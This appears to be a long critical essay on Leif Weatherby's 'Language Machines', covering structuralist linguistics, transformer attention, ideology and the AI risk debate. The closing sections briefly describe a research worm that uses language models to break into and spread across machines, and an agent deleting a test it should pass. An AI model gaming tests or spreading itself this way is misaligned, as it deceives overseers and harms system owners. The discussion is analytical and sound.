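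When Wolfendale first encountered word2vec, he thought it was the clearest vindication of Saussure anyone had produced. The individual numbers in a vector are irrelevant. Two networks that start from different random weights arrive at different numbers but similar relations among the words, much as Saussure's theory of value would lead us to expect. Gastaldi developed this argument in detail, and Weatherby follows him in chapter 4. On this account, word vectors work because they capture the oppositions that structure a language, so that "king" differs from "queen" roughly as "man" differs from "woman". Weatherby adds that this confirmation of Saussure still needs to be explained.

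The famous equation is a little less impressive than it looks. The usual test excludes the three input words as answers, and without that rule the nearest vector is often "king" itself. The Jester also discusses a rival explanation for the agreement between networks. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that large models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, since their internal spaces become easier to align as the models grow. The Jester replies that they converge on a system of values that happens to be useful for navigating the world. That is plausible for two networks trained on text, but Huh's group also found convergence between language models and models trained on images. Text and images depict the same world but, apart from image labels, share no signs.

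### Poetry without poems

Weatherby calls language models "large literary machines", following the poet and programmer Allison Parrish, who argues that they can only write poetry. Parrish starts from J. L. Austin, the British philosopher who studied sentences that perform an act, such as "I promise". Austin held that a promise is "hollow or void" if an actor makes it on stage or a poet puts it in a poem, and he set such cases aside as parasitic on normal speech. A language model cannot promise anything either, so Parrish puts everything it generates in the same class. She uses "poetry" to mean language in new combinations, which a speaker might draw on to make a statement, and distinguishes it from a poem, which somebody has to intend.

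Weatherby reverses Austin's order, treating hollow language as the general condition and the binding promise as a special case that people make out of it. He goes back to 1959, when Theo Lutz, working with the philosopher Max Bense, programmed a computer to combine words from Kafka's *The Castle* into short sentences. His more recent example is an imitation of Wallace Stevens by OpenAI's GPT-3, which includes the line "I must have shadows on the way". He thinks GPT-3 drew on a general poetic capacity of language, which the prompt narrowed down to Stevens, rather than writing a Stevens poem.

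Parrish shows that a model's sentences have no force, but that doesn't make them poetry, since an unsigned lease has no force either. Weatherby therefore needs a positive account of what makes language poetic, and he finds it in Roman Jakobson.

In *Linguistics and Poetics* (1987), first published in 1960, Jakobson distinguished six functions of language. People use it to describe the world, to express feelings, to influence a listener, to check that the line is open ("Hello, can you hear me?") and to explain words. The sixth function, the poetic, concerns the form of the message itself. His best-known example is "I like Ike", the slogan of Dwight Eisenhower's presidential campaign. Its three syllables share the same vowel sound. "Like" rhymes with "Ike" and contains its whole sound, so the word for the feeling contains the name of its object. "I support Eisenhower" expresses the same political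 opinion but lacks these sound patterns, and would have made a poor slogan.

Jakobson explained the effect by two operations, selection and combination. To say that a child is sleeping, a speaker selects one word from equivalents such as "child", "kid" and "tot", and another from "sleeps", "dozes" and "naps", then combines them. In ordinary speech, equivalence matters for selection, while grammar and sense govern the combination. In poetry, equivalence also governs the combination, because rhyme and metre bring similar sounds and rhythms together. Jakobson contrasted this with a definition such as "Mare is the female of the horse", which arranges words to state that two terms are equivalent, whereas a poem uses equivalence to arrange its words.

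### Attention and the heat map

Word vectors supply Jakobson's lists of equivalents but cannot put words in order. They also give "bank" the same numbers whether it means the side of a river or a place that holds money. Older networks for generating text read one token at a time and compressed everything they had read into a fixed-size memory. Another Programmable Mutter reader, who tried to generate clinical notes with these networks in the mid-2010s, recalls that "they couldn't remember the name of the patient". Attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced for translation in 2015, solved this problem. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by a Google team, introduced the transformer, which is built around attention.

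For every token in the text, the network computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's current vector by three matrices that it learned in training. Stacked up, these vectors form the matrices Q, K and V in the formula:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The network multiplies a token's query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, because very large scores would make learning stall. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Here is the calculation for "bank" in "the river bank", with invented numbers, a query of (1, 1) and d = 2:

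| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | (4, 0) |
| river | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.50 | (0, 4) |
| bank | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | (4, 4) |

The output is the weighted average of the values, about (2, 3). Half of the weight falls on "river", so the new vector for "bank" draws heavily on the value for "river". In a sentence about money, the weights would be different. Raschka points out in *self attention* that nobody specifies which words the network should connect. In models such as GPT, a mask sets the weights of all later tokens to zero, so each token's output depends only on that token and the ones before it. GPT-3 performs this operation 96 times in parallel in each of its 96 layers.

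Weatherby sees Jakobson's poetic function in self-attention. In a passage that REINCANTAMENTO quotes, he writes that it is how models learn "how the message relates to itself", and that reference and the other functions "precipitate" from that basis. He calls the model's "value matrix" a poetic heat map and says the next word comes from "a pool of words that show up hot, like on a weather map".

The transformer paper supports part of this, since attention does relate a message to itself. But attention compares only the tokens in the current text, perhaps a few thousand of them. The value matrix has one row for each of these tokens, so it is not a map of the vocabulary, and the word "value" comes from database jargon, not from Saussure. The network scores candidates for the next word only after the last layer. It multiplies the final token's vector by another learned matrix, which has a row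 for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-3), and a second softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities are the closest thing in a transformer to a weather map of hot and cold words.

Weatherby merges comparisons within one text with relations across the whole language when he describes the heat map as "the model's compression of the vocabulary as valued by the attention heads". The slip can be repaired, because the wider language does affect every comparison. In the example, "river" and "bank" match strongly because the learned matrices reflect countless other sentences. One could also say that the output layer offers a list of possible words, like Jakobson's selection, while attention works along the sequence, like his combination. With these repairs, the account is arguably closer to Jakobson than the original.

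It still leaves the word "poetic" hard to justify. Jakobson's poetic function depends on equivalence, while attention weights relevance. "River" is relevant to "bank" but is not its equivalent in sound or sense. Keeping track of the patient's name in the clinical notes belongs to description, yet attention handles it the same way it handles a rhyme. *Updating Roman Jakobson's 'Poetic Function' with Vector Semantics* (Edinburgh University Press, 2025) uses these tools more selectively. It describes training a transformer to detect parallelism in classical Chinese regulated verse, which has four couplets and traditionally requires the middle two to be parallel. The task makes sense only because some lines are parallel and others aren't. Attention operates on a tax form as much as on a sonnet, so attention as such can't be the poetic function.

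Weatherby could appeal to the Greek *poiesis*, "making", and say that he means the power of language to generate more language. That claim is defensible, but Jakobson's analysis of "I like Ike" would do little to support it.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi doubts that attention needs a special theory. His *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) treats it as a way of solving a familiar problem, estimating a function's value at a new point from its values at known points. Attention averages the known values, giving more weight to points similar to the new one. When Weatherby asked him in the Programmable Mutter comments whether attention was "all just stats", Shalizi said yes. Weatherby replied that they agreed, but that he wanted a theory "of how the stats and the language get along".

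Weatherby calls that theory general poetics. Jakobson had made poetics a branch of linguistics, but Weatherby wants to place linguistics within a broader poetics that studies how people and machines generate meaning. The field would cover sports scores on a ticker as well as the poems of William Carlos Williams. He told Manley that bringing literary theory together with cognitive and data science "might not work at all", which would also be informative.

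### Gödel and the form that language and computation share

General poetics presupposes that words and numbers, as Weatherby puts it, "share form". Kirschenbaum reads this as more than a resemblance and cites as evidence the token, a unit that belongs to both systems. This much is easy to accept, since written language comes in discrete units even before a computer processes it.

Weatherby also argues that both systems are open-ended. He calls language "greedy" because it absorbs whatever people do with it. Warren Weaver, who wrote the popular introduction to Shannon's theory, gave "Constantinople fishing nasty pink" as an example of a very improbable string of words, and theorists have quoted it ever since. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" has also been widely quoted. It was supposed to be grammatical and meaningless, but it now means roughly "a sentence that is grammatical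 and meaningless". Weatherby concludes that Chomsky could not separate syntax from meaning even in the sentence he built to do so. That goes too far, because the sentence acquired this meaning from its fame, and English speakers recognised its grammar without relying on that meaning.

Computation is open for a different reason, which Weatherby explains by returning to Gödel's theorem. For each formal system the theorem covers, Gödel constructed a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". The system cannot prove the sentence, which is therefore true. Mathematicians can add it as a new axiom, but the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own. Weatherby infers that computation must keep taking in rules from outside. He thinks a language model combines the greed of language with the incompleteness of computation, and that both are processes of discovery.

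Wolfendale objects that Gödel's theorem is about proofs and that most programs are not proofs. He traces the mistake to Weatherby's moving from mathematics to computation without defining either. He does think the theorem holds a lesson about mathematical discovery, which is that people can use one set of concepts to pose a question they can answer only with another. Anyone who understands whole numbers and powers can state Fermat's last theorem, but Andrew Wiles needed elliptic curves and modular forms to prove it. Wolfendale thinks training a neural network may be a comparable kind of search, but that Gödel's theorem is only a "suggestive symbol" for it.

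The objection rules out Gödel's theorem as an explanation of language models. A transformer computes the next token with a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, which always ends, and no unprovable sentence ever comes up. The theorem also requires a system strong enough for arithmetic. Shalizi points out that a transformer with a fixed window is a Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on a limited number of earlier ones. Such chains are among the weakest devices in the theory of computation. They cannot perfectly generate a string in which 1s always come in blocks of even length, with no limit on the length, though a machine with two internal states can. Weatherby can keep the idea that language and mathematics both grow in ways nobody can list in advance, but only as an analogy.

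### Can a language machine reason?

Wolfendale's larger complaint is that Weatherby has no theory of inference. Wolfendale distinguishes implication, what follows from a sentence, from connotation, what the sentence brings to mind. In many contexts, "that's strange" and "that's queer" literally imply the same things, but "queer" also brings up sexuality and politics, which changes where a conversation is likely to go. Connotations can suggest an inference without justifying it. Language models learn implications and connotations from the same text, and next-token prediction does not distinguish between them. Wolfendale thinks this is why the models have usually been better at consistent style than at consistent logic.

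Researchers at Apple demonstrated the confusion in 2024. They gave models an arithmetic problem about a boy picking kiwis and mentioned in passing that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Smaller kiwis still count, but in school problems a remark like this usually goes with a subtraction.

Wolfendale suggests that reasoning models separate the two. Their intermediate steps let them discard unproductive associations, and training on checkable answers makes the separation clearer. He doesn't claim that they apply explicit rules of inference as a proof assistant would. He agrees with Weatherby that models can learn language as a system of signs separately from its role in thinking, but he thinks what they learn is "pre or proto-cognitive", which further training can turn into reasoning.

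Much stronger evidence has appeared since his review. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had posted the manuscripts, all by an unreleased model, on 6 October. They contained solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reported that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so it rejects a proof that merely sounds like mathematics.

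A theory on which models capture association and form but not logic cannot account for this. Weatherby's defenders can point to his introduction, where he wrote that machines mastered language "before logic, mathematical reasoning, or other features of cognition". He was right about the order, since GPT-2 wrote its unicorn story seven years before these proofs. But that order does not settle whether meaning depends on inference, and an inferentialist can say that the early models had only half learned the language.

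A better reply is that a proof is a text. Lean checks only relations among signs, not numbers or spheres themselves, so formal mathematics is perhaps the best example of signs functioning without reference. This helps Weatherby against people who put reference first, but much less against Wolfendale, because the relations Lean checks are relations of consequence, which he said were missing from the book.

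Weatherby's defenders could also credit the model's logic to the program that checked its proofs. If that program rewarded valid steps during training, the model got its rules from outside, as Weatherby says computation must. But a checker can only reject bad proofs, and someone or something still has to produce good ones. A Programmable Mutter commenter attributes to mathematicians the view that "when an android proves a theorem, nothing happens", because only people supply the meaning. Weatherby cannot make this argument, because it is a pure case of the remainder humanism he rejects.

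The manuscripts do not show that Wolfendale is right about what happens inside the model, since the model could find valid proofs while still relying heavily on association. One test would be to replace every technical term in a problem with an invented word, such as "florb" for "group", and define it from scratch. The implications would stay the same, but most of the connotations would disappear.

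## Ideology, automated writing and the dispute over AI risk

Chapter 6 of *Language Machines* is also about what words bring to mind, but here Weatherby asks what these associations reveal about the people who wrote the training text. He argues that a language model's default output is ideology, by which he means the most common ways of putting words together in a language. Wolfendale's Deontologistics review describes a spectrum from poetry, the search for unusual ways of combining words, to ideology, the stock phrases that occur to everyone first. A prompt can push a model towards poetry, but by default it follows the most common patterns in its training text.

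Ideology in this sense comes in semantic packages, clusters of words that tend to appear together and express a ready-made outlook. A reader who sees the spelling "vaxx" can expect "sheeple" and "masking" nearby, along with "experts", whom the writer distrusts, and "research", which probably means the writer's own. Semantic packages also occur outside politics. "Daddy's Car", widely advertised as the first song by an AI, sounds to Weatherby like the average of many Beatles records. He compares such products to kitsch, which the art critic Clement Greenberg called predigested because it spares its audience the effort that art requires.

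### Ideology on the surface

Most theories of ideology look for it behind what people say. The French Marxist Louis Althusser thought that schools, churches and families train people to take their place in society for granted. The British critic Mark Fisher wrote about "capitalist realism", the sense that nobody can imagine an alternative to capitalism. Both have to infer a hidden condition of thought from its effects. Weatherby calls such theories transcendental and proposes an "expressive" one, in which ideology is the pattern in what people say, taken in bulk. He had already argued in an earlier essay, *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine* (Jacobin, 2023), that language models were new in bringing this pattern to the surface "quantitatively".

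The pattern always comes from a particular group. REINCANTAMENTO points out that a model learns the usage of whoever wrote its training text, often people writing English on certain websites. Researchers found that a substantial share of LAION-5B, a huge set of captioned images used to train image generators, came from Shopify and other shopping sites. A generator that makes everything look like a product photograph may just be reproducing the style of its training images.

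The expressive theory lets researchers count ideology, but makes it hard to distinguish from common knowledge. "Water boils at 100 degrees" is as widely repeated as any slogan. Programs for detecting machine-written text have flagged the US Constitution and large parts of the Bible as probably AI-generated, which Weatherby attributes to how heavily both weigh in the training data. He takes this as cultural pressure in statistical form. But it also shows a limit of the measure, which tracks how familiar a text is, not whose interests it serves. Althusser could at least explain why ideology matters, since in his theory it keeps people turning up for work. Weatherby appeals to Theodor Adorno, who thought that modern ideology no longer needs to deceive anyone. That explains why a true sentence can be ideological, but not which true sentences are.

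### The Handelman example

Weatherby's best example concerns a book on mathematics and the Frankfurt School, the circle of German critical theorists around Adorno and Max Horkheimer. The book is by Matthew Handelman, with whom Weatherby has also written an essay. When Weatherby asked ChatGPT to summarise it, ChatGPT repeatedly reported the thesis that mathematics is socially constructed, which is not Handelman's view. Yet ChatGPT gave a fairly accurate account of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a notoriously difficult book by Adorno and Horkheimer.

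Farrell's Programmable Mutter review quotes Weatherby's explanation at length. Thousands of people have summarised and disputed *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, so the model had plenty to draw on. Far fewer have written about critical theory and mathematics together, and Weatherby thinks two groups dominate that writing. Scholars in the area often say that mathematics is socially constructed. The far right, which blames Adorno's circle for a conspiracy it calls "cultural Marxism", cites the same phrase as proof of the left's relativism. A question that combines critical theory with mathematics therefore brings up these culture-war claims instead of Handelman's actual argument. Weatherby concludes that language models can be "forensic with respect to ideology".

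He introduces this explanation with "I would venture a guess", and it is only a guess, because he could not inspect ChatGPT's training text. The error might come from the scholars alone. It might also be unrelated to mathematics, if the model attaches "socially constructed" to anything that critical theory touches. A simple test would be to ask ChatGPT to summarize invented books on critical theory and chemistry, or critical theory and gardening. If it also described gardening as socially constructed, the culture war over mathematics would not be the cause.

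Confirming the guess would require a model with published training text. Researchers could first check that the model makes the same kind of mistake about several little-known books, since one book is weak evidence. They could then count how often the phrase occurs near "mathematics" and "critical theory", and identify who wrote those passages. They could also train two more copies of the model, one without the far-right passages and the other without an equal amount of academic writing on the topic. If only the first copy stopped making the mistake, Weatherby would be correct about the far right's role in it.

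In February 2023, after a shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt's office for equity, diversity and inclusion issued a statement about coming together as a community and "promoting a culture of inclusivity on our campus". A footnote credited ChatGPT with the first draft. The statement caused an outcry, and the office apologised the next day. Weatherby finds two packages in it, "thoughts and prayers" and the language of diversity offices. The model could produce the statement because administrators had written much the same thing many times before. The office had asked for this genre, so the case is weak evidence about what models do by default. It is better evidence of how formulaic the genre is, since few readers would have suspected that a model wrote the draft without the footnote.

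### Is this the parrot again?

Weatherby describes the output of language models as predigested, which is a little surprising because he began by rejecting the idea that they are stochastic parrots. REINCANTAMENTO raises this objection and answers that the two theories differ about what recurs. A parrot repeats content, namely fragments of its training text, whereas a semantic package is a recurring form, a way people tend to say things. Bender takes the repetition to show that the machine means nothing, while Weatherby takes it to show how mechanical people's own writing had already become.

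This works well for the Vanderbilt example, where the sentences may have been new and only the pattern was old. It works less well for Handelman's example, because what recurs there is a specific claim, "Mathematics is socially constructed." A package without any content would hardly be ideology. The remaining difference from the stochastic parrot is that Bender and her co-authors called its stitching haphazard, while packages are regular enough for someone to predict which mistakes a model will make.

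That regularity interests Sean Barnes, a retired CIA officer and instructor who reviewed the book for the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in March 2026. Intelligence analysts learn to ask who wrote a document and why. A language model's output has no author whose motives they could examine, so Barnes wants them to treat it as a specimen. When the output is false, the mistake may reveal which ideas tend to appear together in the training text, which is useful to someone who studies propaganda. He recommends mandatory checks for bias and would let analysts use models to generate hypotheses, but never final estimates. He also expects adversaries to use language models to spread their own packages of ideas.

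Barnes's advice on mistakes has the same weakness as the Handelman example. A false statement can come from a package, but it can also come from confusion between two similar titles or from chance in the model's choice of the next word. An analyst who reads every error as a clue to the culture will misread the errors that have other causes. It makes more sense to treat an error as a lead and then look for the package in texts that people wrote.

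Barnes also thinks Weatherby generalises too much, because "not everything LLMs produce is ideological kitsch" and the models occasionally produce honest insights. Weatherby can answer that he was describing a default and that his spectrum also includes poetry. But a new proof, like those OpenAI posted in October 2026, is neither a well-travelled path nor poetry in any ordinary sense. The spectrum seems to need a second dimension for whether the text is correct.

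### Language as a service

The book's conclusion turns from what models write to what happens to people who write for a living. Weatherby compares the automation of writing to that of arithmetic. In the 1790s, the engineer Gaspard de Prony divided the work of producing new mathematical tables for the French government among three groups. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into instructions, and a large third group only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage took this as a model for his calculating engines, which were to replace the third group. Weatherby thinks language models divide writing in a similar way. A person acts as manager, deciding what the text is for and approving the result, while the machine does the labour of producing the sentences. Companies can then sell language as a service, on demand.

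He adds a distinction from Marx. A weaver who works at home for a merchant's wage is under the control of capital but still weaves as before (formal subsumption). In a factory, the power loom also determines how the weaver works (real subsumption). Writers have long worked for wages, but Weatherby argues that they now face real subsumption, because someone who corrects drafts all day no longer has the same relation to the act of writing. He told Manley that this is a "pretty ho-hum story about the proletarianization of intellectual labor", which may be why he gives it so few pages.

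In his earlier Jacobin essay, Weatherby warned that such machines could blur the boundary between labour and management. The book's conclusion separates the two rather neatly, but the essay's view has held up better. The UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes OpenClaw, an AI agent that people have installed on millions of ordinary computers, as AI that acts as well as talks. An agent is a program that uses a model to choose and carry out a series of steps. One that plans a report, drafts it and checks the draft has taken over a good part of the work Weatherby assigned to the manager.

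If writing takes less effort, there will probably also be more of it. Wolfendale compares this with email, which made letters almost effortless and now takes up a noticeable part of many working days. He imagines an employee using a model to expand a short summary into a long report, and the recipient using another model to shorten the report into a summary. Both would need to know what information is kept through the two steps.

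Weatherby calls this kind of knowledge rhetoric. According to the critic John Guillory, educated Europeans studied Latin rhetoric for nearly a millennium as a complete training in thinking and speaking. They learned a stock of *topoi*, or commonplaces, and practised combining them. The literary scholar Yohei Igarashi has suggested that language models are producing a new stock of commonplaces, which Weatherby identifies with his semantic packages. Weatherby wants to reunite the two halves of the medieval curriculum, the arts of language and of number, so that students can both recognise a commonplace and understand the statistics behind it.

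Kirschenbaum says, fairly, that the last two chapters only "gesture towards" the theory's implications. Weatherby offers no syllabus. Barnes comes closer by proposing that rhetorical literacy be part of every analyst's core training, alongside checking sources. The medieval arts of language included logic as well as rhetoric, and Wolfendale found logic missing from the book. A student who can identify the "vaxx" package still has to check whether a particular claim about a vaccine is true.

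### Goals without malice

Weatherby dismisses people who fear that AI will escape human control and kill everyone. He told Manley that they are trying to survive "an event that is not occurring", the emergence of superintelligence, and that their fear is based on bad science fiction and worse mathematics. In the book he compares their scenario to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to let an astronaut back into the ship. He calls it "malfunction with a sprinkle of malice added to functional omniscience".

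Weatherby also counts AI risk researchers as remainder humanists. He says they accept that machines will be better at everything and then ask how humans can defend the little that remains. The label fits badly, because these researchers suspect that machines may be able to do everything, and people can object to being killed without believing that humans are unique.

Farrell offers a stronger argument than Weatherby's mockery. As he reads the book, languages and mathematical models of language are systems that can have biases but not goals. He writes that English will never decide to turn people into paperclips, alluding to a thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips out of everything it can reach. Farrell warns that he may have misunderstood parts of the book, but his reading follows naturally from the idea that a model has captured only language.

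The risk researchers' best reply is that an AI system needs neither consciousness nor malice to be dangerous. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in October 2025 that if powerful systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". A construction company can likewise build over an anthill without having anything against ants. The danger comes from a system that is very good at bringing about an outcome that leaves no room for people.

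Farrell's point holds for a network that has only learned to predict text. But developers also train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process selects for an outcome, the score, rather than a pattern of speech. Some researchers also don't base their fears on language models. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), Byrnes says he works little on language models and worries more about a future in which other kinds of reinforcement learning become important again. Farrell and Shalizi note in their Knight First Amendment Institute paper that the myths behind such expectations are at least twenty years older than language models. The age of these myths is a reason to be suspicious of the expectations, but it also means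 that a theory of language models cannot refute them.

A goal can also come from the program around the model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter on a prototype computer worm by researchers from Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere. The worm uses freely available language models to work out how to break into each new machine, then runs the models on that machine's processors so it can continue. The researchers gave it the aim of spreading, and a follower of Weatherby can rightly say that people are responsible for it. The language model inside has no aims of its own, but that doesn't make the worm any easier to stop.

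Weatherby has come close to the risk researchers' argument himself. His essay on AI and bureaucracy, *Our Spreadsheet Overlords* (The Ideas Letter, 2025), attacks a "performance fallacy", the habit of confusing optimisation with intelligence. He points out that nobody concluded IBM's Deep Blue was an intelligent being when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But Soares's argument depends only on optimisation, which was enough for Deep Blue to win.

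Weatherby's own theory raises a further difficulty. He holds that language is separable from intelligence, and that machines have captured language without intelligence. If so, he cannot infer from the nature of language whether further training will produce intelligence. "Not occurring" is then a judgement about the current technology, which has to be reassessed as the technology changes.

### Weatherby in 2026

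Weatherby maintained his position in *Reify This*, a 2026 essay he co-wrote for The Ideas Letter. The essay concedes that language models are risky because nobody can predict their output, but it dismisses the inference from that risk to human extinction as a product of "some of the most irresponsible math ever done by humans".

Weatherby and his co-authors mainly criticise interpretability, research that looks inside models for the causes of their behaviour, partly in the hope of making them safe. Anthropic's researchers trained a second network to find recurring patterns in the numbers that its model Claude computes as it processes text. One pattern appeared whenever the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held this pattern fixed and asked Claude what it was, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Weatherby and his co-authors object that Anthropic used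 a language model to label the patterns, and that similar experiments elsewhere produced nonsense, such as a label for the word "In" that described a capital T or D. They think Anthropic's researchers have repeated the early IQ testers' mistake of treating a statistical summary as a real thing.

The bad labels are a problem for anyone who hopes to make a model safe by reading its concepts. But Anthropic's researchers, unlike the IQ testers, could change the pattern they were studying. When they did, Claude's answers changed too, which is evidence that the pattern affects those answers, whether or not "concept" is the right word for it.

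The essay also criticises Claude's constitution, a document of about 24,000 words that describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have. During training, the model evaluates its own outputs against the document, and the results feed into further training. The essay accuses interpretability researchers of "mistaking a probability distribution for a reasoning soul", yet it grants that the constitution deeply shapes the model's behaviour. Risk researchers could accept both statements. If training can give a probability distribution a lasting tendency to be helpful, it can presumably also give it tendencies that nobody intended, even if the model has no soul.

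In *Reckoning with the Mindless Speech of AI* (2026), an episode of the podcast Robots for the Rest of Us, Weatherby again set out his alternative to treating models as people. In the host's summary, we need not argue about how intent models are on escaping oversight or whether they will kill us, because they have no minds or intentions. This is hard to accept as a reason for ignoring how they behave, since an agent with no intentions can still delete a test it was supposed to pass.

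A risk researcher would blame the training for such a deletion, since a process that rewards passing a test also rewards anything that looks like passing. Weatherby could reply that human writing is full of people who cut corners, so a model continuing a story about a hard task and a deadline may well describe someone cutting corners. Researchers could compare the two explanations by giving a model the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning. If the model cut corners only because of human writing, reinforcement learning should not make it do so more often.

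Weatherby is impatient with talk of extinction, but he wrote in the spreadsheet essay that AI systems are "far more capable—and more dangerous" than sceptics believe. He locates the danger in offices. A spreadsheet can add up numbers but cannot explain what they mean, whereas a language model can turn tables into memos and requests into operations on data. His example is Elon Musk's effort in 2025 to open up the US government's databases. With all records in one place, an official could use a single sentence to request a list of citizens who are Marxists, stop their payments and notify the immigration police. This would require only a willing official, not superintelligence, and an AI agent that obeyed perfectly would make the danger worse.

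*Reify This* is more pessimistic about remedies. Weatherby and his co-authors write that scepticism, regulation and profit-sharing can solve at best "a marginal problem", and that only transforming the technology and the social relations behind it would be enough. They may be right about the large problem, but whether an agent does what it was asked to do is one of those marginal problems, and it matters a good deal to anyone whose pension depends on the database.
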